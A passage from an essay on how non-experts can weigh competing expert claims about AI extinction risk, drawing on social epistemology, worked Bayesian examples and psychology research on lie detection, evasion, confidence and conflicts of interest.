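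Anderson applied her criteria to climate change, starting from a Google search and the Wikipedia articles it led to. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. She also found an opposing petition with 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a relevant doctorate. Scientific American contacted a sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

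Yet in 2010, 48% of Americans thought that claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. Anderson concludes that people are able to judge experts but often aren't disposed to. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people climate authors with strong academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did.

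Anderson's method works well for climate change because the leading experts agree, which they don't on AI risk. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, but a senator who does so still has to vote. He can still apply her tests of honesty and responsibility by checking whether a witness quotes opponents fairly and answers published objections.

### Experts who know what people look for

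Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, worries about experts who have a reason to mislead. He accepts that Collins and Evans's two kinds of social judgement catch the crudest cases, since nobody would go to a doctor who practised behind a dumpster. But the signs people look for are common knowledge, so anyone who wants to seem trustworthy can learn to display them. A coach can train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even those the expert can't really answer. Because the audience can't follow the content, Guerrero sees "virtually no limit to the effectiveness of the coaching".

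Making experts disclose their interests doesn't solve this problem, because almost every expert has some. People who earn nothing from an opinion may still want prestige or influence. If all the experts have a motive to persuade, a layperson learns nothing new from hearing that a particular one does.

The argument is strongest against signs that an expert controls while speaking, such as fluency. Guerrero is less critical of records of past success and of intellectual honesty, such as whether someone has hidden unwelcome results or sold their opinions. He also accepts that local knowledge can help people choose a doctor or a mechanic. But he says the public usually can't find or understand experts' records, so he proposes a public database of experts.

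A German television debate shows how fluency can mislead. In January 2019 Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, argued that the legal limit on nitrogen oxides in the air was needlessly strict. His opponent was an epidemiologist who studied their effects. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts* (a later work with the same main title as Goldman's), describes Köhler as quick-witted, with common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. The debate left the audience bewildered. Viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Köhler had never done research on nitrogen oxides and that the overwhelming majority of scientific experts disagreed with him.

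Grundmann therefore gives debating skill no real weight. He recommends trusting the scientific community to select people who are at least minimally expert, and then accepting the view most of them share. Evidence of fraud or bias is a reason to withdraw that trust, but the absence of such evidence is a poor reason to grant it, since many honest people know nothing about the subject. His advice has the same problem as Anderson's when applied to extinction.

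Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can apply even the better criteria. People who deny climate change accuse mainstream scientists of groupthink and of chasing grants. All scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, so to reject the charge of groupthink, a novice would need to know how much reliance is appropriate in that field, which itself takes expertise. Levy thinks that people use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. He adds that if a track record could easily settle a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. But Anderson's poll figures suggest that disputes also last because many people don't use evidence they could easily find.

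Goodwin gave a more hopeful reply in *Accounting for the Appeal to the Authority of Experts* (2011), arguing that experts stake their reputations on what they tell the public. The reputation works like a bond that an expert forfeits if the statement turns out to be wrong, which makes the expert accountable to people who can't follow the science. A witness coached to sound confident still risks the bond. This is a good reason to take an executive seriously when he says that his company has run a particular safety test, because employees or auditors could soon expose a lie, but it is a weaker reason to believe anybody's forecast about the next fifty years.

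### What a cue is worth

Both sides are partly arguing about quantities, and a rule of probability theory shows which quantities matter:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener gives, before noticing the cue, that the expert is unreliable, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the cue appears with unreliable experts as with reliable ones, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

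In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking an expert is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. 60% of unreliable experts are evasive under questioning, but so are 50% of reliable ones, who may be shy or bound by confidentiality. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, so evasiveness raises the chance that the expert is unreliable from 50% to about 55%. Out of 100 unreliable and 100 reliable experts, 110 are evasive, and 60 of those 110 are unreliable. Any cue that is nearly as common among reliable experts as among unreliable ones will be about this weak.

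Suppose the listener sits on a company's board and knows firsthand of a documented breach, such as a written safety commitment that the chief executive broke. If a close observer would find such a breach with 40% of unreliable executives and 5% of reliable ones, the ratio is 8 and the chance of unreliability rises to about 89%. Among unreliable people, such a breach is rarer than evasiveness, but it is much better evidence because reliable people hardly ever commit one. A listener would need about a dozen independent cues as weak as evasiveness to become equally suspicious.

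Finding no breach is weaker evidence than finding one, as Grundmann's point about honesty would suggest. With these figures, a close observer finds no breach by 60% of unreliable executives and 95% of reliable ones, so finding none lowers the chance that an executive is unreliable only from 50% to 39%.

Guerrero's argument concerns how often unreliable experts show the cue. If coaching reduces evasiveness among them from 60% to 50%, the same rate as among reliable experts, the ratio is 1 and the cue is worthless. If coaching reduces it to 40%, the ratio is 0.8 and evasiveness becomes slight evidence of reliability. A German viewer who distrusted the awkward epidemiologist may have mistaken a cue like this for a sign of unreliability.

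An executive can't undo a breach but can hide it. If concealment cut the share of unreliable executives whose breaches a board member discovers from 40% to 10%, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2. An executive whose breach was discovered would then have a 67% chance of being unreliable. So local discrimination can fail too, but in this example it remains more informative than evasiveness even when concealment prevents three-quarters of those discoveries.

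### Hearing about it from someone else

Few people have a seat on a board, and most of the public learns what insiders saw through reporters. Suppose that a reporter passes on a real breach 90% of the time and alleges one falsely 10% of the time. The chance of an allegation is then:

- for an unreliable executive, 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.42
- for a reliable executive, 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

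The ratio falls from 8 to 3, and the chance of unreliability falls from 89% to 75%. If someone retells the reporter's story with the same error rates, the ratio falls to about 2.1.

False allegations weaken the evidence more than missed breaches do. Reliable executives rarely commit breaches, so about two-thirds of the allegations against them are false. A reporter who caught every real breach but still made false allegations 10% of the time would raise the ratio only from 3 to 3.2. A reporter who still missed 10% of real breaches but cut false allegations to 1% would raise it to 6.7. A reader should therefore care more about how carefully a newspaper checks accusations than about how many scandals it uncovers.

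Readers will also disagree about the error rates, which gives Levy's objection some force. A reader who thinks a hostile newspaper would accuse half of all innocent executives gets a ratio of only 1.3 from the same article. Unless he can check the newspaper's accuracy some other way, his opinion of the executive will depend mostly on his opinion of the press.

| What the listener has (invented figures) | Unreliable experts | Reliable experts | Ratio | Chance of unreliability, from even odds |
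|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the expert evade questions | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Knows of a breach at first hand | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Reads one reporter's allegation | 42% | 14% | 3 | 75% |
| Hears a retelling of that allegation | 44% | 21% | 2.1 | 67% |
| Reads two independent allegations of the same breach | 33% | 5% | 6.6 | 87% |

### Shared cues and repeated reports

Even a strong cue can't help a listener choose between two experts if both of them show it. Suppose he believes that exactly one of them is unreliable, and then learns that each has committed a breach. If the probability of a breach is 0.40 for an unreliable expert and 0.05 for a reliable one, the evidence is equally probable whether the first expert is the unreliable one (0.40 × 0.05) or the second is (0.05 × 0.40), so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of weaker cues. Lab leaders, safety researchers and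 sceptics all have reputations that depend on their opinions about AI, so a listener who discounts everyone with something to lose will discount all three groups and be no closer to choosing. Goldman therefore recommends using interests as evidence only when the experts' interests really differ.

A different mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. If three newspapers print one reporter's allegation, the ratio is still 3. A reader who treats the reports as three separate pieces of evidence calculates 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and becomes 96% sure instead of 75%.

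Goldman proves the same point about experts who agree. When a second expert endorses a claim, the listener should multiply by a further ratio, which is the probability that the second expert would agree with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that she would agree if it is false. If she is equally likely to agree either way, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence, even if she agrees only 40% of the time. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that opinions that depend on one another can sometimes add evidence. For instance, a follower might have chosen her guru carefully, and careful people are more likely to choose one who is right. She would then be more likely to agree with him when the claim is true, so her ratio would be above 1. Agreement among the 241 AI models that answered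 Grace's extinction question is less likely to add evidence in this way, since the models were probably trained on much of the same text.

Independent investigation helps, up to a limit. If two reporters with the same error rates investigate the breach separately and both allege it, the ratio is 6.6, and a third brings it to 7.8. It can never pass 8, because even a reader who was certain of the breach would know only what the board member already knew. To raise it above 8, the reader needs evidence of something else, such as a second breach or a record of failed predictions. Thomas and Buckmaster's advice to combine several questions is therefore sound as long as the answers don't all come from the same source.

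### What to believe after losing trust

A listener who decides that an expert is unreliable still has to decide what to think about AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reliable expert warns 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, while an unreliable expert warns half the time either way. The listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real and a 50% chance that the expert is reliable. After hearing the warning, he should raise the chance of danger to 65%. If he then learns firsthand of the breach, he should lower it to 53%.

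Discovering the breach should return the listener most of the way to what he believed before the warning, because an unreliable expert's warning is hardly evidence at all. He should not lower his confidence to 11%, which is the chance that the expert is reliable. Likewise, catching a sceptic in a lie would be a reason to ignore the sceptic's reassurance, but hardly any reason to think that AI is dangerous.

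## Experiments on demeanour, evasiveness and confidence

Psychologists have tested how well ordinary people detect lies, notice dodged questions and resist unearned confidence. Their experiments quantify some of the cues that listeners use.

### Spotting a liar

In a typical lie-detection experiment, students watch recordings of strangers, about half of whom are lying, and say which ones are. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. The typical recording lasted 52 seconds, and the judges had no training and no polygraph. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

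The judges tended to believe people, so they recognised more of the truths (61.3%) than of the lies (47.6%). They wrongly suspected 38.7% of the truths, so they were about 1.2 times as likely to suspect a lie as a truth. If half of all statements are lies, a statement that a judge suspects has only a 55% chance of being a lie, and one that a judge believes has a 46% chance.

Bond and DePaulo don't think this makes people hopeless at detecting lies. Measured against how much judges differ from one another, people's advantage over chance is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But a senator deciding whether to believe one witness would still be right only 55% of the time, and has little reason to assume he has a special talent. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual judges. The best scored about 75%, no more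 than luck would produce among so many people, and experienced judges did no better than beginners.

Seeing the speaker adds very little to accuracy. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those who only listened and 54.0% for those who did both. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and not measurably worse than people who could both see and hear. So a citizen who reads the official record of a Senate hearing probably loses nothing by not seeing Altman testify, and Collins and Weinel were right to dismiss visual cues such as Nixon's stubble and Marshall's suit.

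Speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed looked less honest. On silent video, judges believed 54% of the speakers with nothing at stake and 47% of those with something at stake. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as anxious and tormented, and that anyone afraid of being disbelieved begins to look that way, even when telling the truth. A researcher who has resigned to warn the public about extinction has plenty of reason to fear being disbelieved.

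When experimenters gave some speakers time to plan, those speakers' statements seemed slightly more truthful, and judges found it harder to tell their lies from their truths. This gives some support to Guerrero's worry about coaching, although comparisons of prepared and unprepared speakers across separate studies are less clear.

People judging honesty in a laboratory also know to look for lies, while voters usually aren't looking for them. In *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, 294 American voters watched an interview in which a presidential candidate was either honest or deceptive. When asked to list their thoughts afterwards, most did not mention deception.

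### Weak cues, not wrong ones

People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because even the right signs are faint. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations by pooling studies of how liars behave and studies of what makes people suspicious.

When researchers in 58 countries asked people how to tell that someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 of those countries concerned the eyes. But eye contact was only weakly correlated with whether judges suspected a speaker (−0.15). Suspicion was more strongly correlated with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) the speaker seemed.

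Judges are mostly right about which signs suggest lying. For instance, liars give somewhat fewer details than honest people (−0.20), and judges distrust statements that lack detail (−0.37). Across 57 such signs, those more closely related to lying were generally also more closely related to suspicion. But the average strength of the relationship was 0.25 for suspicion and only 0.09 for lying, so people react to these signs far more strongly than the signs warrant.

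Hartwig and Bond sum up the problem in one equation:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Judges' conclusions have a correlation of 0.21 with whether the speaker is lying. A statistical formula that combines several signs predicts lying with a correlation of 0.36, and a similar formula predicts the judges' verdicts with a correlation of 0.63. The two formulas' predictions have a correlation of 0.93 with each other. A judge who used the signs perfectly would therefore only reach 0.36. For other things that people judge from cues, formulas like the first one average 0.80.

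The 0.93 is the least certain number, because Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it and calculated it from the other three. Under a different assumption about the errors in the formulas, it falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, but the 0.36 would still be the tightest limit.

Teaching voters to read body language would therefore barely help. Hartwig and Bond think it is more promising to make liars and honest people behave more differently. A senator could try this by asking an executive for details, such as the date of a safety test and who ran it. An honest executive can supply these easily, but a dishonest one has to invent them.

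### Answering a different question

An evasive answer should be easier to detect than a lie, because the listener has heard both the question and the answer. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) staged a political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, and they changed only the question. Some listeners heard the moderator ask about health care, some about illegal drugs and, in one experiment, some about the War on Terror. Afterwards, listeners had to pick the question they had heard from a list of four, so random guesses would have been right 25% of the time.

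| Experiment | Listeners | Remembered the health care question | Remembered the drugs question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Video, no special instructions | 103 | 88% | 39% |
| 2. Audio | 169 | 82% | 54% |
| 3. Video, after rating the speakers | 170 | 84% | 67% |
| 4. Video, no caption | 139 | 85% | 39% |
| 4. Video, with the question on screen | 149 | 95% | 88% |

Many of those who forgot the question about drugs thought the moderator had asked about health care. Rogers and Norton think this happens because people listen to a new speaker mainly to decide whether they like him. In the first experiment, telling people to pay attention to whether the speaker answered the question raised their recall of the drugs question to 69%, while telling them to think about whether they liked him left it at 25%. People who had voted in 2008 missed the dodge as often as people who hadn't.

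In the second experiment, the dodge also did not clearly lower listeners' opinion of the speaker, as long as his answer stayed close to the question. Listeners rated how much they liked and trusted him, and how honest and capable he seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs, a difference that could easily be chance. When he talked about health care in reply to a question about terrorism, 70% of listeners remembered the question and his rating fell to 2.75.

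In the third experiment, listeners who heard the speaker answer the question he was asked, but with pauses and "um"s, rated him 2.78. Those who heard him smoothly answer a different question rated him 3.24.

These experiments measured whether people remembered the question, which is not quite the same as noticing a dodge. The size of the effect also varied a lot. After the same clip, 39% of listeners remembered the drugs question in two experiments and 67% did in another. But the caption made a very large difference, and anyone who reads a transcript has the equivalent of a caption. Of 48 people who read the speaker's answer on paper, 94% could tell which question it fitted.

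When Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, Altman's answer about jobs was close to the question in the same way. Many viewers probably wouldn't have noticed anything missing if Marcus hadn't pointed it out.

### Accusing someone of dodging

Accusations of dodging can be wrong too, and rivals have a reason to make them. David Clementson, a communication researcher, reviewed 810 questions and answers from the US presidential debates of 1996 to 2012. According to Ohio State News' *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*, he found 51 cases where one candidate accused another of evasion, 26 by Democrats and 25 by Republicans. Scientific American reports that the accused candidate had gone off topic in only a third of these cases and had mentioned the topic of the question in all of them.

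By that standard about two-thirds of the accusations were unfair, but the standard is lenient, since a candidate can stay on the topic of taxes for two minutes without saying whether he would raise them. Clementson selected the answers that had drawn an accusation, so his figures are better evidence about accusers than about how often candidates dodge questions.

A speaker falsely accused of evasion may find it hard to convince an audience of his innocence. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* describes two experiments using a news interview in which a journalist accuses a politician of deception. In one, with 259 voters, the accusation of evasion was false, and the politician's rebuttal made no difference to most voters. Voters seemed to believe the journalist automatically. In the other, with 209 voters, reactions depended on whether voters thought journalists had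 a motive to deceive, and this was true for both accurate and inaccurate accusations.

Viewers trust a speaker less when they notice an evasion. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Clementson showed a televised interview to 200 students and 200 older citizens. In some versions the politician answered every question, and in others he responded to one question by switching topics or saying "no comment". Both kinds of evasion made him seem less trustworthy. Rogers and Norton's speaker did not seem less trustworthy after his answer to the question about drugs, perhaps because it was less obviously off the point.

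A reader who hears that a lab leader or a sceptic "refused to answer" should therefore look up the exchange before believing the claim. The Senate's hearing record, for example, contains Blumenthal's question and Altman's reply, so readers can check Marcus's account against them.

### Confidence before and after mistakes

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to contain the true weight. Confident advisers stated an average probability of 95%, and cautious ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight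 after each guess.

Confidence helped the advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong. This reaction is sensible. If an adviser claims to be right 95% of the time, five mistakes in a row practically refute the claim, because they would happen only about once in three million tries if it were true. If he claims to be right 30% of the time, the same mistakes hardly count against the claim, because they would happen about 17% of the time.

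In a second experiment, the participants either couldn't find out how accurate their adviser was or had to pay to do so. Confident advisers now kept their influence even when they were inaccurate. The more confident the adviser, the less interested people were in paying to see his record.

People can also show confidence without saying anything that could turn out to be wrong. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible colleagues or advisers. At first they preferred the confident person. When they learned that he had performed badly, they thought less of him than of the cautious person if he had stated his confidence in words, but still preferred him if he had shown it only through his manner, such as his posture or tone of voice.

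Tenney and colleagues explain this by deniability, because someone who speaks loudly hasn't claimed to be 95% sure. The advantage disappeared when the speaker's manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. So a journalist interviewing a very assured expert can help readers by asking how sure he is, in numbers, and what would show that he was wrong.

Experts don't always exploit their audience, even when they would benefit. *Looking into Crystal Balls* describes an experiment in which people made reports and others judged how well informed they were. A large share of the reports were truthful even when a different report would have been better for the person's reputation.

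### Knowing the situation and knowing the speaker

The 54% figure comes from judges who knew nothing about the speakers' circumstances. J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw ran ten studies in which they gave some judges useful background information. In all but one study, they varied nothing else. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) quotes their conclusion that judges with this information did significantly better than chance. Reid sells interrogation training and has an interest in the result, but the design is good because a difference in the speakers' manner can't explain the improvement.

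Someone who knows the circumstances can compare a statement with what is likely or possible. A director who knows that a safety review hasn't started doesn't need to study the chief executive's face when he says it is finished. If background knowledge let a listener classify three-quarters of lies and three-quarters of truths correctly, her suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of 3. About five independent hunches of the ordinary kind would equal that.

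This is encouraging for local discrimination, since people close to an institution know a lot about its circumstances. But the judges in these studies weren't close to the people they judged. The experimenters told them the relevant facts, and a reporter with the right documents could do the same for the public.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and the speaker knew each other, but included some in which the judge had seen the speaker before. In 21 direct comparisons, this earlier exposure raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%. It also made judges more trusting. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed about 62% of statements from speakers they had seen before and 55% from complete strangers.

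If we assume half the statements were lies, we can also use their adjusted averages to estimate roughly how familiarity changes each kind of mistake.

| | Complete strangers | Speakers seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that judges suspect | 48% | 43% |
| Truths that judges suspect | 42% | 34% |
| Likelihood ratio of suspicion | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Familiar judges miss more lies, but they also accuse fewer honest people, so their suspicions are slightly more likely to be right. The calculation is approximate because the averages come from partly different sets of studies. Seeing a stranger twice is also very different from sitting on a board with him for years.

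Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to think the person they are talking to is honest. They suggest that calling a statement a lie means calling the speaker a liar, which people hate to do to someone they know. Directors who have long worked with a chief executive, and may have chosen him, probably feel this reluctance much more strongly than students in a laboratory. If so, their silence is only weak evidence that he is honest. Their complaints deserve more attention, especially when they can point to particular facts and not just a change of feeling.

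### Lawyers, probabilities and flat denials

A lab leader whose company is about to sell shares has to be careful in public, and his lawyers may tell him to say nothing. Honest and dishonest executives will then decline the same questions, so declining is almost no evidence of dishonesty (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Clementson's viewers would still trust him less for declining, but they might not notice if he smoothly answered a related question instead. Listeners can therefore end up trusting the more straightforward of two executives less. It is more useful to ask whether the legal excuse applies to the question he declined. Securities rules are a good reason not to predict next year's revenue, but a poor reason to refuse to say whether he stands by an old public remark about extinction.

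Safety researchers often speak in probabilities, as Hubinger does about extinction. Listeners who associate ambivalence with lying may trust him less for it, and those who can't check anyone's record will tend to prefer someone who sounds more certain. But someone can state a probability without hesitation, and can be quite certain that a risk is about 10%. The cautious advisers in Sah's experiment claimed only a 30% chance of being right, but a blind guess among the 14 possible ranges would have had about a 7% chance. A participant who ignored them for sounding unsure could have missed good advice.

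A sceptic who flatly dismisses the danger, as LeCun does, has the advantage that confident advisers enjoy when nobody can check their claims. That advantage should shrink when he predicts what AI models will be unable to do by a certain date, because people can find out whether he was right. Some people who warn of the danger are also very confident, such as Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%. A public that rewards certainty will hear too much from both ends of the argument and too little from people who think the risk is 5% or 20%.

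Lie-detection experiments can't show which of these people is right. The students in them knew whether they were telling the truth about, for example, their own opinions or something they had seen, and so did the experimenters. Hinton and LeCun both seem to believe what they say about extinction, so even a perfect lie detector would judge both to be honest. The experiments on advisers are closer to this case, because an adviser can be sincere and still wrong, but participants in those experiments could learn the true weight after each photograph.

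## Evidence on money and other interests

Laypeople can often find out who pays a speaker, and Collins thinks they can sometimes make good use of this information. *Defending Expertise*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of one of his books, gives the example of the tobacco industry, which funded research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. People didn't need to know any medicine to see that the industry was distorting the science.

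Knowing about an expert's financial or other interests helps laypeople judge claims about AI risk only if experts with such interests are wrong more often than experts without them. Laypeople also have to correct for those interests by roughly the right amount.

### Sponsors and results

The best evidence comes from medicine, where both companies and independent researchers test drugs and devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, draws on 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference.

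If sponsored and unsponsored studies tested equally good products, about a fifth of the favourable results in sponsored studies would not have been favourable without the sponsor (1 − 1/1.27 = 0.21). The true share may be smaller, because companies may choose to test products they already expect to work. A reader should therefore trust a sponsored result somewhat less, but would usually be wrong to assume that the opposite result is true.

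The usual technical checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who is getting the treatment. Readers can therefore learn something from who paid for a study that they would miss by carefully checking its methods. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which gives readers a reason to trust the numbers in these studies more than the summaries.

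More recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Sponsors can get such results without anybody lying. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that a company can support academics whose work already suits it, or pay for sound research on a different problem. Tobacco companies, for instance, promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, and the scientists who did that work could have been completely honest.

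### Who pays for research on AI

Studies of technology research have mostly measured who pays and what gets studied, which is easier than measuring who is wrong. The newest, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), is about social media but involves some of the companies that build AI. It examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the articles revealed a tie to readers. Researchers with ties wrote more about users who share misinformation and less about how the platforms work. A platform would want this emphasis, but the study can't show that the money caused it.

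A comparison of journal editors' CVs with public records found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A colleague who works nearby might know about the other 86%, which gives local discrimination an advantage even for a cue as simple as money.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences. Industry had funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without acknowledged funding. This shows that companies have influence in the field, but their papers may be cited more because they are better.

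Companies also concentrate on particular safety topics. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly worked on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, misinformation or the power of AI to persuade people. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation.

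A closer equivalent of Cochrane's comparison exists for AI software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* reports that the software found 94% of fractures in four industry-funded studies and 89% in eleven others. It correctly cleared 86% of the images without a fracture in the industry-funded studies and 90% in the others. These differences are small and uncertain, and they point in opposite directions.

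There is decent evidence that money affects which questions researchers ask about technology, but little evidence yet about how much it changes their answers. None of these studies can show whether interests distort forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows the right answer to compare the forecasts with. Readers know which way to correct for a drug company's interests, because the company plainly wants its drug to work, but it is much less obvious whether an AI company gains more by frightening people or by reassuring them.

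### Jurors and expensive witnesses

Courts are a good place to study how laypeople respond to an expert's pay, because jurors often hear how much an expert witness charges. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three experiments in which mock jurors heard scientific testimony. In one experiment they varied the witness's fee and credentials, and in another they varied his fee and how often he had testified. Jurors tended to see highly paid witnesses who testified often as "hired guns", and did not like or believe them.

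In the third experiment, some jurors heard simple testimony and others heard a more complex version. The expert's fee mattered mainly when the testimony was complex. So people seem to rely on money as a cue when they can't assess the argument, and most people can't assess the arguments about AI risk.

That is reasonable, but the experiments don't show that the jurors were right. The experimenters assigned the fees, so within the study a highly paid witness's testimony was no worse than a low-paid one's. In a real court, a high fee may mean that the witness says whatever clients want, or that the witness is good and in demand. The same doubt applies to an AI company's safety researcher who earns a very large salary.

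### When the adviser admits the interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the usual remedy, but it can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which some students advised others on the value of coins in a jar. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses read a note about the adviser's pay directly under the advice.

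The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which describes the experiment with 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
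| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised their advice by $4.00. Estimators became more suspicious, but the gap between the advice and their guesses widened by only about $2.50, and that increase could have been due to chance. They ended up less accurate than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may feel it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned, and that they may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect.

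Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People generally guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, though the individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time, disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly.

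A later direct replication of the house-price experiment again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. It found little or no effect on the estimators' accuracy, although in the two studies combined, estimators earned less with disclosure than without it. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes listeners' judgements worse.

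Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when listeners can punish them, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. For example, some advisers knew the range that contained the true value and gave a number outside it. Real advisers often mean well, and they can usually claim that they did.

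AI risk resembles the coin jars in this respect. No one has established a plausible range for the chance of extinction, so an expert who biases his estimate up or down can't be caught. He may not notice he is doing it.

Even a blunt warning may not stop a number from influencing people. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the suggestions. Voters may likewise be influenced by Amodei's 25% or LeCun's near-zero even if they distrust the person who gave the estimate.

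Closeness to an expert can also make people worse at taking the expert's interests into account. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors, but few could imagine the gifts influencing their own doctor. Sah (2023) adds in *The paradox of disclosure* that people who hear about an adviser's conflict of interest may trust the adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation.

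Graham, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, reviewed 81 studies from medical research and concluded that disclosure policies do little to reduce the risk of bias. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure did help when advisers could avoid the conflict altogether, because it gave them a reason to do so. An academic can turn down a company's grant and a policy adviser can sell his shares, but the founder of an AI company can't avoid having an interest in it, so disclosure helps less in his case.

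### What each group stands to gain

Lab leaders own or run companies whose value depends on what people believe about AI. In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, three TechCrunch journalists discussed whether the company's warnings would help or hurt it, according to *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Sean O'Kane joked about how Anthropic's lawyers would tell investors that the product might kill everyone and thereby harm the business. Kirsten Korosec thought investors might well pay more for a company with such powerful technology.

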